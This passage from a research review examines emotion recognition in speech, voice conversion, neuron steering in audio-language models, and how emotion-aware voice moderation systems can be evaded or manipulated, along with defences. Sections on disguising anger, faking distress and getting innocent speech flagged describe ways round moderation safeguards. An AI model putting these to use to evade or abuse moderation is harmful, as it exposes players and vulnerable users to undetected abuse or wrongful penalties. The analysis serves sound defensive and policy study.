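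These points justify some care, but they apply less to a table of layer and gate numbers, which is useless to an outsider without access to the model's weights, than to other material researchers might publish. Anyone who can upload a file can use altered recordings that already fool a deployed moderation system. They can also use a plain description of the sounds that make a closed system misjudge anger, because it works without the weights. In both cases, researchers have good reason to tell the operator first and delay publishing the details.

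A model's weights are more useful to an attacker than a list of neurons derived from them, because the weights allow both the neuron search and the gradient attack. In 2021, OpenAI published the weights of two versions of CLIP, and a catalogue of every neuron in one of them, while it was still deciding whether and how to release larger versions. The developers of the four large audio-language models in the August study have already released their weights.

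## Changing the emotion in the speech itself

In the August paper's ethics statement, Zhao and colleagues also warn that people could intervene on a model's neurons to induce or suppress emotion in the speech it generates, making synthetic media more persuasive or voice systems more deceptive. This misuse involves no attack on a recogniser. The person runs the model, so they can set its gates directly.

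Emotional voice conversion (EVC) changes the emotion heard in speech while keeping the words and the speaker's identity. Zhou, Sisman and colleagues (2021) mention in *Emotional voice conversion* that people could use it to disguise their emotions.

### Right about the sound, wrong about the speaker

An angry caller who adds adversarial noise still sounds angry to people, so a recogniser that labels the speech "calm" is wrong. If the caller instead converts the voice to sound calm, the label is correct for the recording, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the caller is calm.

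Training a recogniser to ignore small disturbances therefore does nothing against EVC. The caller also doesn't need to know which recogniser is in use, because any system that agrees with human listeners should give the label the caller wants. This mostly removes the transfer problem.

Suppressing emotion has a drawback for the speaker, though. If someone shouts at other players to frighten them but the players hear a calm voice, only the words remain threatening. Inducing emotion doesn't have this drawback, since a faked plea for help is meant to convince people as well as software.

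The sound also does not reveal whether a change is deceptive. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Edited Audio*, give the example of "I'm fine", which an editor could make sad or threatening without changing the words. They argue that the harm depends on disclosure, consent and what the listener relies on, and that a detector cannot observe any of these in the waveform. Detectors of altered emotional speech can establish at most that somebody changed the recording.

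### Learning from successful conversions

In March 2026, researchers reported what they believe is the first neuron-level study of emotion control in LALMs that produce speech. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Kimi-Audio neutral recordings and instructed the models to make the speech angry, happy, sad or surprised while keeping the content.

The recordings came from the Emotional Speech Database (ESD), which Zhou and colleagues made in a studio with ten English and ten Chinese speakers. Each speaker read their language's set of 350 sentences in five emotions. The March researchers used only the English speakers. They used six of them to search for neurons and two more to tune the settings, and kept the last two for testing.

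When asked to change the emotion in speech, LALMs often refuse, paraphrase or invent content. The researchers therefore recorded gate activity only from conversions that had the requested emotion and preserved the words. They collected up to 50 such conversions per emotion, ranked the gates with the selectors already used for recognition, and kept the top 0.5%. Using only ten conversions gave unstable results. Going from 50 to 100 did not strengthen the effect much, but it reduced side effects on other emotions.

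The researchers used two automatic judges to label the emotion in the output. The first, emotion2vec+large, is a classifier that works mainly from the acoustics and correctly labelled 97.6% of a sample of genuine ESD recordings. They added the second, a larger LALM called Qwen3-Omni-30B, to check how much the words affect the label. The next table shows how often (%) each model produced the requested emotion before any intervention, with emotion2vec's figure first and Qwen3-Omni's second.

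| Requested emotion | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.13 / 10.93 | 3.73 / 12.93 | 10.60 / 16.00 |
| Happiness | 45.40 / 10.13 | 2.13 / 5.33 | 39.60 / 7.87 |
| Sadness | 52.20 / 21.60 | 2.33 / 9.80 | 42.89 / 31.93 |
| Surprise | 2.67 / 5.07 | 0.07 / 3.47 | 7.13 / 6.67 |
| Average | 25.10 / 11.93 | 2.07 / 7.88 | 25.06 / 15.62 |

(The averages published for Kimi-Audio do not match its rows, so the ones here are recalculated.)

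All three models are poor at EVC. The test set contains 1,500 neutral clips, so Qwen2.5-Omni's 0.13% for anger amounts to two clips. The judges' results also differ widely. emotion2vec accepted more than four times as many of Qwen2.5-Omni's happy conversions as Qwen3-Omni did, but almost none of the angry ones that Qwen3-Omni accepted.

Some of the low scores may be due to errors by the judges, since a judge that does well on genuine recordings may do worse on synthetic ones. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared software predictions with human ratings of emotional speech from 13 synthesis systems. Most entrants' software predicted neutral too often and surprise too rarely.

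### Four interventions

The researchers tried four ways of altering the selected gates in Qwen2.5-Omni: steering, deactivation, adding to the gate values and clamping them. Steering worked best. Adding and clamping had some effect for sadness but gave no consistent gains across emotions.

Deactivating an emotion's neurons made the model worse at producing that emotion on request. In the recognition experiments, a neuron might only have been helping to pick an answer from a list. This task had no list, so the result reduces that doubt. However, every successful angry conversion followed an instruction that named anger, so some of the selected gates may respond to the instruction rather than to the emotion in the speech.

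Someone trying to evade a moderator would need to remove anger that is already in a recording. The deactivation experiment didn't test this, because every conversion started from neutral speech. It shows only that deactivation can stop a model from adding anger.

### What steering gained and what it cost

The table shows how results for Qwen2.5-Omni changed as the gain rose. A gain of 1.0 doubles the selected gates and a gain of 2.0 triples them. The middle columns show the percentage-point change in the share of conversions with the requested emotion.

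| Gain | emotion2vec | Qwen3-Omni | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 19.00 |
| 0.3 | +0.78 | +0.37 | 19.33 |
| 0.5 | +2.00 | +1.13 | 20.67 |
| 1.0 | +4.27 | +3.60 | 29.65 |
| 2.0 | +8.89 | +20.67 | 203.65 |

At a gain of 1.0, the effect is specific to the emotion. Steering neurons for an emotion other than the requested one changed the match rate by only +0.34 and −0.05 points, and steering random gates changed it by +0.52 and +0.01. Even after the improvement, only about 29% of conversions had the right emotion according to emotion2vec, and 16% according to Qwen3-Omni.

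The word error rate compares a transcript of the output with the original sentence:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of words replaced, *D* the number left out, *I* the number added and *N* the number of words in the original. Replacements and omissions together cannot exceed *N*, but additions have no limit. If the original is "see you on Monday" and the model produces "see you on Monday and do not even think of being late", the model keeps all four original words but adds eight, so the error rate is 8/4, or 200%.

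A rate of 203.65% therefore means that the model added, on average, at least one word for every word it was asked to keep. A few very long outputs could account for much of this. The speech still sounded natural, with an estimated score of 3.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.00 before steering. The researchers conclude that steering changes the meaning but leaves the speech well formed.

This may be because the steered neurons are in the language model, which generates the words and also shapes the voice, so amplifying them can change both the words and how they are spoken. A judge that takes the words into account may count an output with new, angrier words as a success, even though voice conversion is supposed to keep the words the same.

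This may explain part of the jump in Qwen3-Omni's figure at a gain of 2.0, where the words changed most, but it can't fully explain the judges' disagreement. In Kimi-Audio, steering at a gain of 1.0 raised the match rate by 1.19 points according to emotion2vec and 7.65 points according to Qwen3-Omni, although the word error rate rose only from 2.82% to 4.74%.

### What listeners heard

The researchers also asked 20 people to compare 100 pairs of outputs from Qwen2.5-Omni, one steered at a gain of 1.0 and one unsteered, and to choose the clip that better matched a given emotion. The listeners did not know which clip was steered. They chose the steered clip in 62% of comparisons and the unsteered one in 27%, and were undecided in 11%. They chose the steered clip most often for happiness (69%) and least often for anger (54%).

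So people can hear the difference, and the test does not depend on either automatic judge. A 62% preference is consistent with a gain of only four points in the match rate, because a voice can become slightly sadder without its label changing. The listeners judged which clip was closer to the emotion, which is a much easier standard to meet than sounding convincingly angry or distressed. They may also have responded to changes in the words.

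Human listeners also helped in the search for neurons. When the researchers used conversions that listeners had approved, the resulting neurons gave somewhat smaller gains (3.15 and 2.92 points), but the word error rate rose by 5.56 points instead of 10.65. The two searches selected mostly different neurons (average Jaccard overlap 0.12), though in similar layers. Better filtering could evidently reduce the damage to the words, so the trade-off in the table is not fixed.

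### Where steering fails

Steering had almost no effect in MiniCPM-o-4.5. The match rate changed by −0.20 and +0.40 points, and the word error rate did not change. The reason may be a shortage of successful conversions. If the 1,200 clips available for the search behaved like the test clips, emotion2vec would have accepted about one surprised conversion and Qwen3-Omni about 42, before any check on the words.

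The gains transferred unevenly to new speakers in Qwen2.5-Omni. Those for anger remained strong, and those for surprise shrank but stayed positive. Sadness dropped noticeably, and happiness gained nothing or got slightly worse. With only two new speakers, it is hard to tell whether these differences come from the emotions or the two voices. The new speakers also read some of the same sentences that the researchers had used in the search, which made the test easier.

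The researchers then repeated the search in Qwen2.5-Omni's speech synthesis module. Steering the neurons they found changed the match rate by only +0.12 and −0.42 points and had almost no effect on the words or the naturalness. The module may simply render an emotion that the language model has already determined. This makes it harder to change the tone without changing the words, because the only neurons that work are in the language model, which also chooses the words.

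The March study supports a limited version of the warning about generated speech. Steering emotion neurons can push the output towards a chosen emotion enough for people to notice. However, the effect is small at gains that keep the words intact, and it varies with the model and speaker. The models also start from a low level.

### Tools that need no neuron list

Systems built for emotional speech do much better. *Emotion-Aware Prefix* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds an emotion control to VEVO, an existing voice converter, and tests it on the same ten English speakers from ESD. The share of conversions classified as the target emotion rose from 42.4% to 85.5% using emotion2vec, and from 47.5% to 91.2% using a second classifier. The researchers rely more on the second classifier because their system uses emotion2vec internally. The word error rate fell from 10.08% to 6.28%, and ten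 listeners preferred the new system's emotion in 75.2% of trials.

These results come from favourable conditions. Yang and colleagues trained the system on other recordings of the same speakers, and the system needs a sample of the target speaker already expressing the target emotion. Accuracy dropped to 54.0% when they withheld that sample from the stage that produces the final sound.

*SEmoEdit* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the emotion in a recording without any training. It uses text-to-speech models that build a spectrogram in small steps. At each step, it compares the direction the model would take for speech with the original emotion and for speech with the target emotion, and shifts the recording by the difference. It can replace an emotion, set it to an intermediate strength or erase it, which covers the suppression that the March study left out. The edited voice sounds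 somewhat less like the original speaker. When the sample of the target emotion came from a different speaker, the voice also drifted towards that speaker, so Xie and colleagues first convert the sample to the original speaker's voice.

Other systems take a written instruction. According to the *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (2025), emotion accuracy across Chinese and English rose from 54.8% to 66.6% after one edit and 71.1% after three. The model could also edit speech from closed-weight commercial synthesisers. However, accuracy depends heavily on the test. On ESD, Yang and colleagues measured only 20.9% for the same model after two edits.

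The methods most similar to neuron steering shift many of a speech synthesiser's internal values at once. *EmoSteer-TTS* (2025) derives the shift from pairs of neutral and emotional recordings, without retraining the synthesiser. *EmoShift* (2026) learns the shift, and users can scale it to make the emotion stronger or weaker. Neither method requires identifying individual emotion neurons.

Yang and colleagues' system needs an emotional sample, which a person disguising their own voice can easily record. Someone faking another person's distress probably has no such sample of that person, but they could use the method in *SEmoEdit* to take the emotion from a different speaker.

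## What emotion-based moderation relies on

The warning's fourth premise is that moderation relies on emotion enough for a changed emotion label to change the decision. If a moderator goes by the words, an angry player gains nothing by sounding calm. Zhao and colleagues name affective content moderation as a target but don't describe a system that does it, so the evidence has to come from research on toxic speech and from what companies publish about their own tools.

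Moderation can involve emotion in three ways. A platform can treat an angry voice as evidence of abuse. It can look for distress so that someone can help a user who may be in danger. The operator of a voice assistant can limit the emotion in the assistant's speech, for example to stop it from sounding hurt when a user wants to leave. Most of the research concerns abuse.

### Does emotion help to detect abuse?

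*Toxic Speech and Speech Emotions* (Lin and Emmanouilidou, 2022) tested this on 630,000 voice clips from a gaming platform that users had reported as abusive. An expert on Microsoft's policies labelled each clip toxic or non-toxic, and about five clips were non-toxic for every toxic one.

The researchers trained a network to detect toxic speech from the sound alone. They then trained a second network on emotion, froze it, and fed its internal features to the toxicity detector, which learned how much weight to give them. They tried four versions of the emotion network. One learned arousal and valence from IEMOCAP, and another learned sentiment (negative, neutral or positive) from the same recordings. A third learned sentiment from five public collections, and the fourth learned customers' attitudes from 110,000 clips of support calls.

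In the table, precision is the share of flagged clips that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic clips that the detector flags.

| Emotion information added | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 47.3 |
| Arousal and valence | 38.4 | 45.7 |
| Sentiment, one collection | 39.3 | 45.3 |
| Sentiment, five collections | 39.1 | 46.7 |
| Attitude | 38.4 | 47.4 |

Sentiment helped most, but only slightly. For every 1,000 toxic clips, the original detector caught 473 and wrongly flagged about 756 harmless ones. With sentiment from one collection, it caught 453 and wrongly flagged about 700. A slightly stricter threshold on the original detector might have had a similar effect. Training a single network on both tasks was worse, cutting recall from 47.3% to 37.6%.

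The detector also learned to give emotion little weight, mostly below 0.2 out of 1. Lin and Emmanouilidou suggest this is because negative emotion is so common in these clips. Most of the emotion they heard when labelling 300 clips by hand was negative. If harmless players are also angry, anger does little to distinguish the abusive ones. However, the clips all came from user reports. A system that screens every conversation would process more cheerful speech, so emotion might be more useful there.

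In *ToxicTone*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with newer speech encoders. They collected 52,062 short Mandarin clips from the web, and at least four people labelled each one. About 32% were toxic. The emotion features came from emotion2vec+large, the classifier used as a judge in the March study of voice conversion. The scores below are F1 scores for toxic speech, which combine precision and recall.

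| Main input | F1 without emotion (%) | F1 with emotion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57.49 | 62.47 |
| Speech, encoder trained on meaning | 54.04 | 56.68 |
| Speech, encoder trained on sound | 60.89 | 60.62 |
| None | – | 47.96 |

Emotion alone predicts toxicity poorly. Flagging every clip in the test set would score 48.6, slightly more than the emotion features did. The features do carry some information, since 57% of the clips they flagged were toxic, but they missed more than half of the toxic clips.

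Adding emotion helps a system that otherwise has only a transcript, but not one whose encoder already captures the sound well, presumably because that encoder picks up the same cues without emotion labels. The best combination used the sound encoder, the transcript and emotion, and scored 64.16. Luo and colleagues did not test the encoder and transcript without emotion, so it is unclear how much emotion contributed.

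These results probably understate the role of the voice. To save the annotators' time, Luo and colleagues kept almost exclusively clips whose transcripts a text classifier had rated very likely toxic. This removed nearly all speech with harmless words but hostile delivery, for which a moderator would need the voice most.

### Harmful delivery, harmless words

*Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 32,561 English speech clips, built to cover this case. In 6,728 of them, only the delivery is toxic. The paper also introduces ToxiAlert, a detector built on the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0 and trained to predict the type of harm and whether it lies in the words, the voice or both. The table shows how often each model identified the right type of harm when only the voice conveyed it.

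| Model | Sarcasm (%) | Horror (%) | Sexual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 4.98 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 31.17 | 11.42 | 10.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.12 | 63.20 | 23.20 |
| ToxiAlert | 91.56 | 97.60 | 98.13 |

This evidence suggests that a speaker's voice can determine how speech should be moderated, but general-purpose audio models often miss vocal cues. Qwen2-Audio misses nearly all of them, which fits the earlier finding that such models rely on the words.

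ToxiAlert's lead is probably inflated. More than a third of the collection is synthetic. GPT-4o wrote harmless sentences, and a speech synthesiser read them in the voices of characters the researchers had chosen to sound toxic. If most of the safe clips are real recordings, a detector could do well partly by recognising synthetic voices. Ba and colleagues also tested a version of ToxiAlert on DeToxy-B, an older collection of real speech with toxic words. This version caught 81% of the toxic clips, but its balanced accuracy of 72% implies that it flagged about 36% of the harmless ones.

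They also tested one commercial moderation service, NetEase's Yidun, which flagged almost nothing in their collection. It caught only 0.2% of the toxic clips in DeToxy-B, where the words themselves are offensive, so tone alone doesn't explain the result. A service set up for different content or a different language would behave the same way.

The table omits anger because Ba and colleagues found consistent voice-only harm only in the three categories it lists. The best evidence that delivery matters therefore concerns sarcastic, frightening and sexual voices, and the emotion neurons in the 2026 studies don't represent any of these.

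### What companies say about their systems

ToxMod, a voice moderation system from Modulate, is the clearest case of deployed emotion inference. Pappas (2021) explains in *How ToxMod Learned to Listen* that the system checks whether a speaker sounds angry, sad, worried, malicious or icy, and whether they are laughing, crying, whispering or shouting. It calculates a risk score from these signals, the transcript, the participants' ages and past bans, whether they are friends, and how the others react. The studio's human moderators then decide what to do about the conversations it flags.

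Slides from Modulate describe a first stage, triage, that picks out the conversations worth analysing, and a second stage that analyses their tone. Modulate's current product page, *Voice intelligence for games & social platforms*, still lists tone, intensity and escalation among the signals. The page also advertises automated action in real time, so a human does not necessarily review every decision.

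ToxMod operates at a large scale. Call of Duty's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) says the game uses it to moderate voice chat. Since the launch of *Black Ops 6*, the publisher Activision has sent over 8 million warnings and taken over 8.3 million enforcement measures. These totals include text chat and usernames, and do not show how often emotion affected a decision.

Other companies describe the voice in broader terms:

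- The game platform Roblox wrote in *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) that classification depends on volume and tone as well as words.
- AWS's *Detecting toxic speech* describes a feature of Amazon's transcription service that uses tone and pitch alongside the text. It handles only recorded US English.
- Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, listed emotion among the inputs when it announced its Safe Voice tool in 2023.
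- AMD's *Real-Time Moderation with Ctrlvox* presents a tool from the company Databiomes in which emotion encoding is one of four components.

Roblox's system is the most relevant of these to the warning because the company has published a classifier. Roblox (2026) released the third version in June, with support for 22 more languages, and reports that its internal systems handle 10,000 requests per second at peak. Anyone can inspect the published model, which makes the third premise easier to satisfy than for the other systems, but the live system may use a different version or different thresholds.

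According to Roblox's model card, its classifier takes in up to 30 seconds of audio and returns one score for each category of policy violation. It was trained on 300,000 hours of voice chat. Anger may well raise some of those scores, but the classifier is not an emotion recogniser. It has no "angry" label to flip, and a list of emotion neurons from an LALM would not describe its units.

Ctrlvox runs entirely on the player's own computer, which raises a different problem of access. Running locally is good for privacy because the audio stays on that computer, but it also gives the player a copy of the moderation software.

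None of these companies publishes how much emotion counts in a moderation decision. Their descriptions, several of which are marketing, support the claim that real moderation systems use vocal tone, but they don't show that changing the emotion label alone would often change the outcome.

### When a changed emotion changes the decision

An invented moderator shows what the answer depends on. It gives each remark a text score *t* for how abusive the words are and an anger score *a* for the voice, both between 0 and 1, and combines them into the log-odds of a flag:

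*z* = −3 + 4*t* + 1.5*a*

The probability of a flag is 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), and the moderator flags anything above 50%. For comparison, the last column shows a system that ignores the words and flags any anger score above 0.5.

| Invented remark | Text | Anger | Probability of a flag | Combined system | Anger alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous insult, angry voice | 0.6 | 0.8 | 65% | Flag | Flag |
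| The same insult, calm voice | 0.6 | 0.1 | 39% | No flag | No flag |
| Clear threat, calm voice | 0.9 | 0.1 | 68% | Flag | No flag |
| Shouting at a broken controller | 0.05 | 0.9 | 19% | No flag | Flag |

In the combined system, a calm voice prevents a flag for the ambiguous insult but not for the clear threat. Emotion affects the decision only when the text score is between 0.375 and 0.75. The system flags anything above that range, however calm the voice is, and nothing below it, however angry the voice is.

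These limits don't apply to a system that detects only anger, because anyone it classifies as calm can say anything without being flagged. The fourth premise holds completely for such a system, but none of the companies above describes one, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that it would be a bad product.

The width of the borderline range depends on the weights, which are invented here. If anger had a weight of 4, the same as the text, it could determine whether any remark with a text score below 0.75 was flagged. Lin and Emmanouilidou's detector learned to give emotion a small share, which supports the narrower range, although their weights applied to a network's internal features rather than to finished scores.

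The formula also treats the two scores as independent, but both come from the same recording, so an alteration that changes the anger score may also change the transcript. A classifier like Roblox's does not separate the two at all. An experiment on such a model would need to measure how often altered audio changes the policy decision. The attacks on emotion recognisers described earlier counted changed emotion labels, so their success rates do not apply to moderation.

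Human review helps more with false flags than with evasion. A moderator who listens to a wrongly flagged clip can clear the speaker, but nobody listens to a clip that stays below the software's threshold unless another player reports it. Player reports limit evasion because the victim still hears the insult. Activision uses both automatic detection and community reports.

A moderator who hears an evasive clip can correct the software's mistake if the speaker added adversarial noise, but probably not if the speaker converted the voice.

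### Making innocent speech look abusive

Someone can also exploit this dependence on emotion to get harmless speech flagged. In the invented example, friendly banter with a text score of 0.6 gets a probability of 39% when the voice is calm, so it passes. If someone makes the voice register as angry, the probability rises to 65% and the system flags the banter. A system that tested only for anger could flag even "good morning".

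This is harder than hiding one's own anger because the attacker has to influence another person's audio. It is most plausible where a platform accepts recordings from the person who complains, and much less so where the platform captures the audio itself.

Systems that weigh other people's reactions have a related weakness. According to Pappas, ToxMod considers whether a comment provoked rage or fear in the listeners. This is sensible, since the same words can be a joke among friends and an attack on a stranger, but it also means that people without technical skill could make a harmless remark look worse by pretending to be frightened. ToxMod's use of past bans and friendships may reduce this risk, but Modulate gives no figures.

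A wrongly accused speaker is worse off than a platform that misses some abuse, because the speaker may lose access to voice chat and has to contest a score they cannot see. An operator could reduce this risk by never letting an emotion score raise the penalty when the words are harmless.

### Calm abuse and loud play

Emotion can mislead moderators even when nobody is attacking the system. Some threats are made quietly, and groomers are friendly on purpose. Pappas gives the example of an adult talking one-on-one with a preteen girl, with no outburst and no offensive language. In cases like this, ToxMod looks for patterns of behaviour, such as repeated private conversations with younger players and requests to switch to another platform. An anger score would not help here, and it could do harm if it made the conversation look safe.

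Games also produce a lot of harmless shouting. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 clips are abusive, and that the speaker sounds angry in 60% of the abusive clips and 15% of the harmless ones. A system that flags anger would then flag 12 abusive clips and 147 harmless ones, so more than 90% of its flags would be wrong. These figures are for a perfect anger recogniser, and emotion recognition in natural speech is far from perfect.

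Real systems that combine words and tone still make many mistakes. According to AWS's service card for its toxicity feature, current as of November 2023, the system correctly passes at least 94% of harmless speech from each of 65 demographic groups. On a synthetic test set, it recognised at least 61% of toxic statements about each of 13 identity groups. AWS estimates that someone who uses toxic language within five turns of conversation has a 90% chance of being detected, while a harmless speaker has a 23% chance of being penalised over the same number of turns.

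AWS calls the second figure low, but conversations last longer than five turns. If errors were independent, a 23% chance over five turns would mean an error rate of about 5% per turn, and a harmless speaker would have a 64% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in 20 turns. In practice, most of the errors will involve certain voices and games, so the average player will be wrongly flagged less often than this and a few players more often. AWS advises customers to test thresholds on their own recordings and to include human review where appropriate.

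A deliberate attack on the emotion score may not stand out much from these everyday errors in a platform's statistics. It would matter more to the people targeted by a persistent abuser who has found a way to avoid being flagged.

### Distress, and the voices of assistants

When a platform looks for distress, a missed case can end in death, and hardly anyone is trying to evade detection. Pappas mentions crying, unusual quietness and increasingly intense talk of self-harm as signals. He describes plans for gentler responses, such as pointing the player to sources of support.

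The most likely failure is missing someone's distress, because distress often has no distinctive sound. *EmoNet-Voice* (2025), a benchmark with 40 emotion categories, reports very low scores for subtle, low-arousal states. The tested systems averaged 0.123 for emotional numbness and 0.118 for concentration, compared with 0.617 for teasing. Someone who describes self-harm in a flat voice may therefore go unnoticed unless the system also analyses the words.

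Some users may hide distress to protect their privacy. Faking distress is the more serious form of manipulation because it can divert help from people who need it.

With a voice assistant, the monitored speech comes from the operator's own model. The operator could run an emotion recogniser on that speech and block anything that sounds threatening or manipulative. Anyone who can steer the assistant's neurons controls the model and could remove the check, so knowing which neurons affect emotion would do little to help them evade it.

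### What the law requires and forbids

China's Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI interaction services, which came into force on July 15, 2026, require some companies to look for signs of users' distress. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five government agencies issued the measures jointly. They respond to the spread of AI companion apps, and the law firm Latham & Watkins lists emotional dependency and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks that worried the authorities.

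Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in China that imitate a natural person's personality, ways of thinking and style of communication in continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). This description fits a companion app but not voice chat between human players, so the Measures have little bearing on the kind of moderation ToxMod does.

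According to Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use. The duty to detect distress does not require speech emotion recognition, because the provider of a text chatbot can look for distress in typed messages. For a voice companion, though, tone is an obvious signal, and a provider that relies on it is subject to all the errors described above. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that the Measures hold providers liable for noncompliance.

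The Measures also limit what the companion may produce. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, Article 8 prohibits verbal abuse and content that encourages or glorifies self-harm or suicide. These limits concern content, which can be harmful in any tone of voice.

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 has banned such inference in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre, for example, generally may not use emotion recognition to monitor how its staff feel. The ban does not cover players in a game.

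Whether a voice moderator counts as an emotion recognition system under the Act depends on what it infers. The recitals exclude tools that only detect obvious features, such as a raised voice or a whisper, unless they use those features to infer emotion. A tool that detects shouting would therefore fall outside the definition unless it also concluded that the speaker was angry. It is less clear whether the definition covers a classifier that goes straight from audio to a policy score. The definition gives developers some reason to avoid explicit emotion labels, and avoiding them would also leave an attacker without a label to target.

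Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires operators of emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them. It also requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, a rule that IAPP says applies from August 2, 2026.

Emotion recognition is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it names adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for other high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until the earlier date, a provider may sell an emotion recogniser for voice chat in Europe without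 having to show under the AI Act that it withstands altered audio.

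## Making emotion recognisers harder to fool

To help a recogniser withstand altered audio, providers can change its training, process each recording before classification, or limit the effects of a wrong emotion label. Most research on such defences concerns other speech tasks, such as recognising spoken digits or checking who is talking. The few tests on emotion used plain classifiers, not LALMs. In the most demanding of these tests, defences raised accuracy under attack from almost zero, but accuracy stayed far below its level on unaltered speech.

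### Training on altered speech

Adversarial training shows a recogniser altered recordings while it learns. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, state its aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, *y* is the correct label and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging alteration δ within a size limit. The outer minimisation chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss, averaged over the training clips, as small as possible. In practice, the training program attacks the current model, adjusts the weights to resist that attack, and repeats. These attacks find only an approximate maximum, so a stronger attack may still succeed later.

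Adversarial training usually loses some accuracy on unaltered audio. One explanation is that ordinary training teaches a model to use every cue that helps, including faint ones that an attacker can easily erase. For example, if a slight hiss happens to accompany the angry clips in a collection, a recogniser that relies on the hiss will score better on that collection, but anyone can add or remove a hiss. Adversarial training discourages the model from using such a cue, which makes it harder to fool but also loses the accuracy the cue provided.

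Hoedt and colleagues found that adversarial training of models that rate the emotion of film music lowered the average correlation between the models' ratings and those of experts from 0.73 to 0.67. They also tested a network that first estimates seven musical qualities, such as dissonance, and derives the emotions from those. Without adversarial training, this network resisted attacks about as well as the adversarially trained models, though its correlation was also 0.67.

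The most informative results for speech come from *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026), which tested recognisers built on the speech encoder wav2vec 2.0 with four emotions from IEMOCAP. The attacks could add a disturbance at least 30 decibels quieter than the speech, or at most about 3% of its overall amplitude. A clip counted as correct under attack only if the recogniser withstood four different attacks on it.

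| Training | Accuracy on unaltered speech (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.5 | 0.8 |
| Stabilised final layer | 64.8 | 9.8 |
| Stabilised layers throughout | 65.2 | 26.5 |
| Stabilised layers and wider margins | 64.0 | 29.6 |
| Full adversarial training | 62.6 | 38.7 |

Full adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered speech by 4.9 points and raises it under attack by 37.9. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a recogniser that labels everything "neutral" is impossible to fool and would still be right 25% of the time if four emotions were equally common.

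The three rows in the middle of the table follow from a simple condition. An alteration moves the recording's internal representation by some distance *r*, and the representation lies at some distance *m*, the margin, from the nearest point where the answer would change. The answer is safe if

*r* < *m*

Mousavi and colleagues first trained the encoder on 100 hours of unlabelled speech so that altering the audio changes the encoder's values less in every layer, then froze it and used ordinary emotion clips to widen the classifier's margins. The loss in the first stage also includes a term that keeps the encoder's values for clean speech close to the original ones. Without this term, the changes caused by altered audio shrank by 93%, but accuracy on unaltered speech fell by about 21 points, averaged over emotion recognition and three other tasks. An encoder can evidently become stable by discarding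 information that the classifier needs.

This method's advantage is that several recognisers can share one stabilised encoder. The first stage took 18.9 hours on one graphics processor and the second took 0.37 hours per task, while full adversarial training took 10.7 hours per task. For an operator who needs only an emotion recogniser, full adversarial training would therefore take less time, and it would also give more protection.

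### The 2018 GAN defence

*Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition* (Latif, Rana and Qadir, 2018) describes an early SER defence that tried to clean the recording instead. It used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator was trained to turn acoustic features from noisy speech into clean ones, and the discriminator was trained to tell the generator's output from real clean features.

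The recogniser only separated positive from negative emotion. Its error rate on unaltered speech was 31.65% on FAU-AIBO, a collection of children talking to a robot dog, and 43.59% on IEMOCAP. Latif and colleagues then added background noise from a café, a meeting or a station. They compared the GAN with two other defences, adversarial training and adding random noise to the training clips. The table shows percentage error rates before and after two of these defences.

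| Collection | Noise | Random noise in training | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAU-AIBO | Café | 56.87 → 54.02 | 68.82 → 38.31 |
| FAU-AIBO | Meeting | 52.58 → 49.24 | 62.58 → 36.02 |
| FAU-AIBO | Station | 53.57 → 48.51 | 66.87 → 35.14 |
| IEMOCAP | Café | 64.58 → 56.73 | 65.87 → 49.20 |
| IEMOCAP | Meeting | 63.88 → 52.57 | 67.70 → 48.18 |
| IEMOCAP | Station | 66.87 → 60.87 | 69.87 → 46.24 |

The GAN lowered the error by 17 to 32 points, and random noise lowered it by 3 to 11. Adversarial training did much better than random noise but not as well as the GAN, though Latif and colleagues present its results only in charts.

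The comparison is shaky, because the error rates before defence differ between the two experiments by up to 13 points for what should be the same noise. Some of these rates are also strange, because with two classes, noise that simply hid the emotion should push the error towards 50%, not 70%. On IEMOCAP, even the cleaned speech gave results barely better than chance.

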